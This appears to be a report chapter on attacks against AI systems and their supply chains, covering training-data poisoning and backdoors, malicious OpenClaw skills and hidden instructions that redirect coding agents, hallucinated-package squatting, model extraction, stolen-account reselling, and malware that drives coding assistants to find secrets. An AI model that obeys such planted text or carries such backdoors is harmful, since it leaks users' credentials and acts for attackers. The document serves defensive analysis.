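In all these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training set, but a real attacker has to get it in through someone else's collection process. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

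In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined comment sections as a way to poison training text, since strangers can use them to add words to pages they don't own. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools that built an open training set. The text extraction software kept 72% of the comments, and later filters for language and quality kept 5.5% of those.

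Multiplying these figures gives each attempt about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would need roughly 190,000 attempts, most of them on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, which ordinary spam software could easily do.

These estimates may overstate how easily an attacker would succeed. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would remove. Their poisoned comments also averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the nonsense type of poison, the type that worked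 with 250 documents, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

Planting false claims in a model may be the more realistic goal for a propagandist or an unscrupulous advertiser. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, their largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to less than three percentage points.

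In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. The two studies tested different behaviours, and neither used a model with more than 4 billion weights, so it is hard to say whether poisoning would be easier or harder against the largest commercial models.

Data poisoning counts as a new mechanism because the harm comes from what a machine learns, so the attack could not exist without AI. Sophos has no evidence that real attackers use it, which is somewhat reassuring, but a well-made backdoor would leave very little evidence. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because even a perfectly hidden backdoor must eventually do something visible.

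### Shared model files

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model also has to trust whoever published that copy. Some older file formats for models can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when somebody loads the file, so an attacker can use a model file to deliver ordinary malware. Scanners can look for the malware, and formats that store only numbers prevent it.

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to find because the file may contain no malicious code, only slightly different numbers. An attacker can download a respected model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and publish the result as an improved version. This requires no access to the original developer and far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

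Performance tests are unlikely to reveal the change. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which backdoors deliberately fine-tuned into models survived later safety training. A company can't count on its own fine-tuning to clean a model from an unknown source, so it needs to know where the file came from.

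### LiteLLM and the stolen keys

Attackers can get in more easily through the software around a model. LiteLLM is a free package that lets programmers send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. An application that uses it needs a password-like key for each model provider, and often runs on a server that holds keys to other services.

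In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM after first tampering with Trivy, a scanner that programmers use to check their software for known flaws. According to BoostSecurity Labs, TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March using an automated account that belonged to the Trivy project. LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran the scanner automatically whenever they built a new release.

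eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* describes the next step. The poisoned scanner read the memory of the machine that built LiteLLM and found the token that authorised new releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. TeamPCP could then publish its own versions of LiteLLM without changing the project's public source code, so a programmer who inspected that code would have seen nothing wrong. Other accounts of the break-in also mention a maintainer's compromised account.

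The two malicious versions searched for passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. One ran when a program loaded LiteLLM. The other could run whenever anyone used Python on the machine, even if LiteLLM wasn't loaded. PyPI no longer carries either version, but stolen keys can still work after the package is removed. The security company Sonatype advises victims to replace every exposed credential and consider rebuilding the affected machines, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

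Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that TeamPCP took cloud-service keys and access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store their code, and profited from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. A partner with a working key can enter a company's systems as an employee would, copy or lock its files, and demand payment, so TeamPCP didn't have to break into every victim itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* quotes FBI official Brett Leatherman, who thought the credentials came from "likely thousands of downstream environments" and expected more intrusions and extortion attempts within weeks.

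TeamPCP's method doesn't require AI. It stole a credential from one project, used it to poison the next and collected more credentials there, and it did the same to tools with no connection to language models. AI made LiteLLM a more valuable target. LiteLLM became popular because companies wanted to use several models at once, so it held the keys to all of them in one place. An intruder with those keys can then use an organisation's AI systems, which is a separate and newer problem.

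Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly found that, across early 2026, attackers were using traditional supply-chain tactics against the libraries, connectors and add-ons around AI models, but had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its investigators are more likely to notice stolen passwords than a hidden backdoor. But the finding fits attackers' incentives, because a criminal who can get a company's cloud keys from a poisoned package has little reason to spend months trying to corrupt a model.

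### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for it to follow and sometimes scripts for it to run. Anyone could register as a developer and publish skills on its marketplace, ClawHub. A skill that runs on the owner's computer normally has all the owner's permissions, so a criminal can attack the owner through a skill without finding a software flaw.

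In early February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Of the malicious skills, 335 used the same trick. Each looked like a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a video summariser, but its instructions said the user had to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers. In the same month, VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, identified 314 malicious skills from a single publisher.

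Other counts of malicious skills vary widely. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports that the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco count of more than 800, or roughly 20% of the marketplace. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classified only 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious. The audits took place at different times and used different definitions. A few publishers also uploaded skills in bulk, so the number could change sharply when one of them arrived or when ClawHub removed their skills. None of these counts shows how many people installed a malicious skill, which would be a better measure of the harm.

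The most careful count covered two other collections of skills, mostly for coding agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, gathered 98,380 skills in January and flagged 4,287 that contained suspicious patterns. They ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and watched whether it sent the passwords anywhere or did something else it shouldn't. After checking the results by hand, they confirmed 157 malicious skills, about 0.16% of the total. One actor, who copied the names of well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of them. The true number may be higher, because the team never ran the skills it hadn't flagged. The collections removed all 157 after the team reported them.

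*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for AI add-ons, and concluded that most were supply-chain abuse and "not a new class of attack". Criminals have long hidden password stealers in browser extensions and phone apps in a similar way.

Some skills contained written instructions that changed what the agent treated as its identity and goals, which a malicious package can't do. Liu and colleagues found that attackers tended to specialise either in stealing data with code or in manipulating the agent with text. Manipulating the agent with text combines a supply-chain attack with prompt injection, and a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss it.

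OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub, including its written instructions. This should remove crude copies, but probably not every skill whose author has tested it against scanners. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes malicious skills that got past automated scanners. Some stole data, and others used the agent to commit financial fraud.

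### Using the assistant's own habits

Coding assistants also choose packages for their users, and attackers can try to influence the choice. Assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because language models generate plausible text, which can include invented names. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, note which invented names keep appearing, and publish a malicious package under one of them. Any person or agent who then follows the same recommendation will install the malicious package.

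In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Across 576,000 code samples from 16 models, on average at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. When the team repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because registering an invented name is only worthwhile if models are likely to recommend it again.

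These rates are for models from 2024 or earlier and would be a poor guide to current ones. Many assistants can now look up a package before installing it, but this stops helping once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists.

Criminals have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names and waited for someone to mistype one. They can do the same with package names that an AI model invents. This could affect more people than one programmer's typing error, because a model may suggest the same invented name to thousands of users.

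An attacker can also write a package's description to make an assistant comparing packages more likely to choose it. The description might repeat the words programmers use when asking for such a tool and claim that the package is secure and well maintained. It need not contain any instructions to the model, so a prompt injection filter might not flag it. The nearest evidence comes from assistants that answer questions using stored documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five malicious documents per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Choosing a package is a different task, and a competitor with millions of users may be harder to displace.

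This persuasion resembles what website owners have done for decades to rank well in search engines, but an agent may install what it finds, while a search engine only shows it. According to *SKILLLITE*, the European Union's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described in June 2026 a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that had tricked both developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

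A company can prevent most of these mistakes by letting its agents install only packages from an approved list. The list would exclude invented names, however convincing, and unknown packages with flattering descriptions. But LiteLLM would have been on many companies' lists in March 2026. Approving specific versions and waiting a few days before accepting a new one would have helped more against that kind of attack.

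## What changes when an attacker gets deeper into a model?

A list of approved packages protects what goes into an AI system, but attackers can also target the finished model. What they can do depends on how much access they have. Some can only send the model questions, as any customer can, while others have its weights or can change the data it learns from.

### Black-box and white-box access

A black-box attacker can learn about a model only from its answers, while a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the weights. Many real cases fall in between. For example, an attacker might know which open-weight model a company started from but not how the company fine-tuned it.

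The weights let an attacker calculate an attack that others would have to find by trial and error. In the case of the altered stop sign, the attacker uses the weights to compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, give the formula for one of the simplest attacks of this kind:

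altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

The sign of the gradient tells the attacker whether to make each pixel brighter or darker, and one calculation covers the whole picture. The attacker keeps the size of the change, ε, small enough that a person won't notice it. Without the weights, the attacker would have to alter the picture, submit it and see whether the answer changed, perhaps thousands of times.

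In practice, there are at least five levels of access.

| Access | What it allows | What it costs | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Trying different wordings; copying some of the model's abilities | Normal usage fees | Inside knowledge |
| A stolen or pooled account | The same, in bulk and under other names | A stolen key, or a cheap subscription from a reseller | The full price, and an account of their own |
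| Permission to fine-tune | Weakening refusals; adding new behaviour | Training fees, and examples that the provider can inspect | A new trick for every refused request |
| The weights | Running and changing the model in private; calculating attacks | Hardware, and a break-in if the weights are secret | The provider |
| The training pipeline | Planting hidden behaviour in every copy | Anything from a web page to a break-in at the developer | An existing weakness in the model |

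Deeper access to a model is sometimes easier to get than shallower access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and anyone with a website can try to get a poisoned page into a training set, but using a company's account without permission takes at least a working key.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction requires only queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works against a model that classifies images. The attacker collects pictures, which need not be the ones the target was trained on, submits them to the target and records the answers. Each answer may be a single label, such as "cat", or a set of probabilities, such as 80% cat and 15% fox. The probabilities reveal more about how the target classifies images. The attacker then trains a new model on the pictures and answers.

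Two measures of the copy are its accuracy, the share of test pictures it gets right, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose the target and the copy each classify 90 out of 100 pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different ones. They disagree on 20 pictures, so the copy's fidelity is 80%, even though its accuracy is 90%. A competitor who wants a working product would care most about accuracy.

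Someone planning a further attack would care more about a third measure, transferability, which is how often an altered picture that fools the copy also fools the original. The attacker has the copy's weights, so they can use them to calculate attacks and then try those attacks on the original. Queries can therefore give a black-box attacker some of the advantages of white-box access.

The same method works on language models, with questions and written answers in place of pictures and labels. AI companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they call it distillation. It becomes an attack when someone uses it on another company's model without permission.

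In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Like many recent models, Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it usually shows users only a summary. The attacker tried to make it reveal the full reasoning, which would be more useful for training another model than the answers alone. Google concluded from the range of questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning.

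Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in the same month, describes a much larger operation. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

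Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. One request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

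Anthropic made these accusations against its competitors and used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the competitors' models. But other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

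A copy only approximates the original's behaviour, and is likely to do so poorly on subjects the attacker didn't ask about. Anthropic also warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because an attacker collecting good answers would probably leave refusals out of the training set. The copy would also lack the separate software that filters requests and checks for suspicious accounts, since training on the original's answers doesn't reproduce it.

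Extraction costs much less than developing a leading model, but the attacker still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it. This probably explains why the extraction attempts Google found came from private companies and researchers around the world. Google says the risk is mainly to companies that provide models, not to ordinary users. Those companies include smaller firms, such as one that sells a model tuned for financial analysis.

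### Stolen accounts and their resale

Most criminals want to use a good model cheaply rather than train their own. One way is to use somebody else's account, which security companies call LLMjacking, from "large language model" and "hijacking".

The thief needs either an API key, which programs use to access a model, or a login to the cloud account that pays for the model. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected these keys and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that other thieves use malware to search programmers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain keys in plain text. Thieves most often get in with a stolen cloud credential.

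An attacker can start with a stolen login that has no access to any AI model. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The cloud service initially blocked the intruder from using its models. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, gave them more permissions and completed the remaining steps for model access in the account's own control panel. The service received nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before it slowed them down. Many appeared to come from the intruder's customers.

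The security company Sysdig named the technique in May 2024. It estimated that an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response business, saw victims incur charges of over $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before they cut off the thieves. Because Sysdig's figure is an estimate and Mandiant's come from actual incidents, comparing them doesn't show how quickly the problem has grown. Mandiant reports only that it handled "several" cases, but Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group says in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* that his team saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem.

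Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining uses up computing power gradually, whereas a stolen AI account can produce an enormous bill within hours. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. The victim may also lose the use of its AI systems if the thief exhausts its quota. CrowdStrike has seen attackers run up bills just to hurt the victim.

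Different criminals often handle the theft and the sale. The resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", combine stolen keys from many companies behind a single service and charge for access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* gives their prices as $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words. One service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250.

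One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 per call, far more than a short question would cost, so the customers were probably submitting very long inputs or running agents. The service had several outages, which Google attributes to victims finding the thefts and cancelling their keys. Some other sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Discounts on these markets reach 97%.

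Google sees this market as a sign that attackers now need AI models, much as they need servers and stolen passwords. It calls the cost of advanced models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The average price of AI accounts on the criminal forums Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, which suggests demand is rising faster than supply.

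Some thieves use stolen access for attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who installed a backdoor that queried a language model for ways to carry out its instructions. But discounted access also appeals to programmers and students who have no plans to attack anyone. Nobody has published a breakdown of what resellers' customers do with the models, so the size of the market is poor evidence of how many attacks use AI.

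### How pooled accounts hide their users

A provider usually looks for misuse in an account's history. One question about a company's email system may be innocent, but twenty questions that move from its staff list to its login page are more suspicious. A pool of accounts spreads one person's questions across many histories and mixes them with other people's. If the provider closes one account, the software managing the pool sends the next request through another.

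Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a group linked to China that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to combine accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another Chinese-linked group, UNC6201, tried to use a script that registered premium accounts and immediately cancelled them. Such scripts can keep supplying an attacker with new accounts to replace any that are lost.

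The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation also reached Claude through commercial resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The same kind of service can therefore hide companies copying a model, spies, and customers looking for a lower price.

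A stolen corporate account hides an attacker even better. The requests appear to come from an established, reputable bank or retailer, and an investigator who traces them will reach the victim first. But every request still goes to the provider, which can record it, and the model may still refuse. An attacker needs deeper access to avoid both the records and the refusals.

### Fine-tuning and the weights

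Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a customer can choose examples that weaken the model's refusals. An attacker who does this no longer needs a new jailbreak for every request. But the provider runs the training on its own computers, so it can inspect the examples, test the altered model and close the account.

An attacker who has the weights can do the same training in private. The developer can't see the prompts, filter the answers or switch the model off. If the model is open-weight, the attacker only needs to download it and have suitable hardware, which for the largest models means many expensive chips.

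Attackers also steal computing power. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States, have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. @IT describes another case, in which an intruder used a leaked GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account and set up an AI system inside it. The intruder then requested a larger allowance of Nvidia chips for the account and ran several large machines at the company's expense.

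A model running on a victim company's server leaves traces in that company's bills and logs, but none with an AI provider. Much of what Google and Anthropic publish about misuse comes from watching accounts on their own services, so their reports probably undercount attackers who run models themselves.

If the developer keeps the weights secret, an attacker has to break in or recruit an insider to get them. A successful thief would have the model itself, with all its abilities, which no amount of extraction can guarantee. The developer also couldn't disable the stolen copy, whereas it can cancel a stolen key within minutes.

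The value of that theft depends on the thief. An ordinary fraudster can already download a good open-weight model, so stealing a closed one might put them only months ahead. A rival company or a state might value those months highly, especially if the developer kept the strongest version from the public. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on the leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracked. But it can't rule out unnoticed attacks, and it can see much more of Google's own systems than of other developers'.

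Companies' own models may be easier targets. According to @IT's account of a September 2026 report by Google, state spies and data thieves are seeking companies' proprietary models, along with the training data, prompts and document collections that make them useful. LB.ua adds that large companies increasingly want to run customised models on their own servers, and will be responsible for protecting them. A thief could also threaten to publish a customised model unless the owner paid, as extortion groups already do with stolen files. That threat would be more serious if the company had trained the model on confidential records, because the model might reproduce them.

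### Does more access lead to more sophisticated attacks?

Deeper access makes more sophisticated attacks possible, but attackers may have no reason to carry them out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue this from the economics of crime in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A security measure works by making an attack harder or more expensive, and a sensible attacker takes the easiest route that reaches the goal, so one who can get past a filter by guessing won't spend weeks on a mathematical attack.

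They quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at Sophos, who thought the expensive part for an attacker was engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise, rather than calculating an input that fools a model. Many simpler attacks already got past Sophos's detection, so he saw little reason to give this kind priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks that used gradients and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most looked different from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

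A 2021 contest gave a similar result. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Research papers tend to measure attacks by the number of queries they use, but a criminal might prefer to use twice as many and finish sooner.

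Gradients are also less useful against real systems. Facebook's spam defences have several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past every layer, so even complete knowledge of one model would solve only part of the problem. The spammer may also learn the result late, and can't tell from it which layer blocked the post.

This evidence has limits. A phishing page made with gradients might look much like one made by hand, and an incident database contains only what people noticed and reported. At the end of a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their cases also predate the spread of chatbots and concern models that detect spam or fraud.

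Researchers often assume that attackers have more access than most companies allow. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems and asked what outsiders could access. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send queries and see the results, and in 25.1% they had no access. Only 7.7% of respondents said the model itself was public, and 6.6% said the training data was. Outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack of the stop-sign type in 4.1% of cases, and enough for a version that doesn't require the weights in 34.6%.

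Companies' query limits also differed from what researchers assume. About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 40 published extraction attacks and found that 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range in which few companies set their limit. An attacker facing a typical company system would therefore often have too few queries for the published method, or far more than it needs.

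The survey took place in mid-2023, and about a quarter of respondents skipped at least one question about access. It also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about today's public chatbots, which almost anyone can query. And it measured the access that companies give outsiders, but an intruder with a stolen password can get more. Grosse and colleagues criticize how researchers set up their experiments, but they don't dismiss the attacks. They found that all six types of attack they studied were possible against some of the systems.

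The 2026 cases fit the argument about easy routes. Thieves used leaked keys to reach expensive models, and Anthropic accused companies of using fake accounts and large numbers of ordinary-looking questions. Attackers who install open-weight models on stolen servers have white-box access, but the reported benefits are free computing power and privacy. In these cases, deeper access made attacks cheaper and harder to trace, but didn't make the methods much more advanced.

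Defenders still have good reasons to plan for a well-informed attacker. Secrecy can fail suddenly, for example when an insider copies the weights, and an attacker can use extraction to build a substitute model to practise on. Keeping the weights secret may only slow an attacker down. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could do much the same thing by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever worked best. Sophisticated methods also become easier to use once somebody turns them into software, and elShehaby and Matrawy ran their gradient attacks with a ready-made library.

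elShehaby and Matrawy studied systems that look for intruders in network traffic, which outsiders can't normally query, let alone inspect. They call white-box access to such a system "highly unrealistic" but assume it on purpose, because a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one with less. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that simpler neural networks with fewer inputs were harder to fool, sometimes more so than complex ones trained specifically to resist attack. A company could use that result without knowing how much its attackers know.

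But a white-box test covers only the kind of attack the tester runs. A detector that withstands every small, calculated change may still miss a phishing page unlike anything in its training data, which was the most common problem in the 2022 sample. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. A company should therefore assume a well-informed attacker when deciding how far to trust a defence, but look at what attackers already use when deciding what to fix first. In 2026, the first fix is often to find the API keys that its programmers have left in plain text.

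## What can an intruder do with an organisation's own AI tools?

A stolen API key lets a thief use a model at somebody else's expense, but it doesn't usually give access to the mail, files and servers that a company has connected to its AI assistant. An intruder who has broken into an employee's computer can often reach those through the assistant, because the employee has already installed it, logged in and approved its connections. The assistant is then both a target of the attack and a tool for it, and its access determines what the intruder can reach through it.

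An intruder working from an employee's computer doesn't need prompt injection, because they can type requests as the employee. The requests come from the right account on the right computer, so the model and the software around it have little basis for flagging them.

### What an assistant adds to a break-in

Suppose an intruder controls a programmer's laptop and wants to reach the company's payment system. Without an AI assistant, the intruder has to work out which servers exist, who looks after them and where the passwords are. Scanning the network and opening hundreds of files take time, and security software monitors for both.

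An intruder can ask the company's AI assistant which team runs the payment system and how that team releases new software. The assistant searches the company's documents, messages and code, as it does for everyone else, and summarises what it finds. If it can also run commands or edit shared projects, the intruder can ask it to do those things. This traffic runs between the assistant and systems it uses every day, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar programs and connections may not detect it.

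How much the intruder gains depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. Some assistants can open only what the employee can open, so the intruder gets no new access but finds things much faster, including files the employee had forgotten about. Other assistants have their own account, with enough access to serve several departments, and may fetch material that the employee could never have opened. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which the instructions come directly from an intruder instead of from a hostile email.

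Intruders have long used their victims' own software in a similar way. Most companies have administration tools that run commands on remote computers, copy files and create accounts. An intruder who uses those tools doesn't have to bring malware that a scanner might recognise. Security specialists call this "living off the land", and Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* adapts the phrase to "living off the local prompts".

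An administration tool does exactly what its command specifies, so an intruder has to know what to ask for. An AI assistant can work out the details of a vague request, which helps an intruder who doesn't know the company. But the assistant is less reliable, because it may refuse, overlook the important file or make up a file that doesn't exist. Many assistants also send each request to an outside provider, which gives investigators an additional record.

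### Malware that asked the assistant for help

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts its downloads at 4.6 million a week. According to Snyk's *weaponizing ai coding agents for malware in the nx malicious package*, attackers altered the project's automated release process on 24 August 2025 so that it would send them the token for publishing new versions. Two days later they published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these stayed available for just over five hours.

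The theft of the token resembles the attack on LiteLLM seven months later. The new part came after a programmer installed the package. The malware checked the computer for an AI coding assistant (Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q). If it found one, it started the assistant with a written request to search the computer and list files likely to contain secrets. Hive Pro, a security company, says that the malware also used options that let the assistant act without asking for permission. The malware then posted the stolen data to a public page on GitHub, where other criminals could also have collected it.

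The malware already ran with the programmer's permissions and could have searched the files itself, so the assistant gave it no extra access. The assistant helped by judging which files mattered on a computer the attackers had never seen. An ordinary search program finds only the kinds of file its author thought of. A malware scanner may also be less likely to flag a request in English than code that searches for passwords.

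It is hard to say how much this helped, because the malware also collected tokens and keys by ordinary means. Hive Pro counts more than 20,000 stolen files and over 1,700 affected users, and says many stolen tokens still worked days later. Kurmi calls Nx the first documented case of malware using AI assistants for this purpose, but "one of the first", as Gooding and colleagues put it, is the safer claim.

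In May 2026 the security company Socket found other attackers using a variation of this method, in a campaign called TrapDoor that had published 34 malicious packages in 384 versions. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain*, the packages contained hidden instructions that presented password theft as a routine security scan, meant to get Claude or Cursor, another coding assistant, to carry it out. The Nx malware started the assistant and gave it orders directly, whereas TrapDoor left text for the assistant to find. A model that resists prompt injection well might therefore have stopped TrapDoor, but that resistance would have helped less against the direct request from Nx.

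### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the altered settings

In November 2026 Google described attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The group got in by posing as recruiters and persuading employees to run harmful scripts. It then moved into the companies' internal repositories of shared code and changed the settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Launching Claude Code would then download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME, Help Net Security reports.

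A settings file can make Claude Code run a command whenever it starts. A team might use this to check that everyone has the right software. If the file is stored with the project, every programmer working on it receives a copy, so one change by an intruder can reach people who would never have answered a recruiter.

Ordinary software, not the language model, reads the file and runs the command, so even a model that never obeyed a prompt injection would not prevent the attack. Attackers have altered start-up files for decades, and the coding assistant adds another one they can alter. Programmers may launch the assistant several times a day.

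MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot. In a company where several AI assistants have tokens, an administrator could easily mistake another one for a legitimate connection.

More than one group uses this method. Phoenix Security, which sells security software, describes a campaign called Miasma that altered Claude Code's settings and the written instructions that GitHub Copilot reads from a project. Somebody published the attack code, and Phoenix Security says it saw other operators building their own versions within 48 hours. The company also says conventional vulnerability scanners can't detect the attack, which is plausible because they look for known flaws and here the software is working as designed.

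### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In initial findings published on 3 November, Binance said that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, describes the sequence of events.

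In June an engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tampered installer while trying to install an AI coding tool, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and who his colleagues were. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a fictitious company and downloaded a programming test that contained malware.

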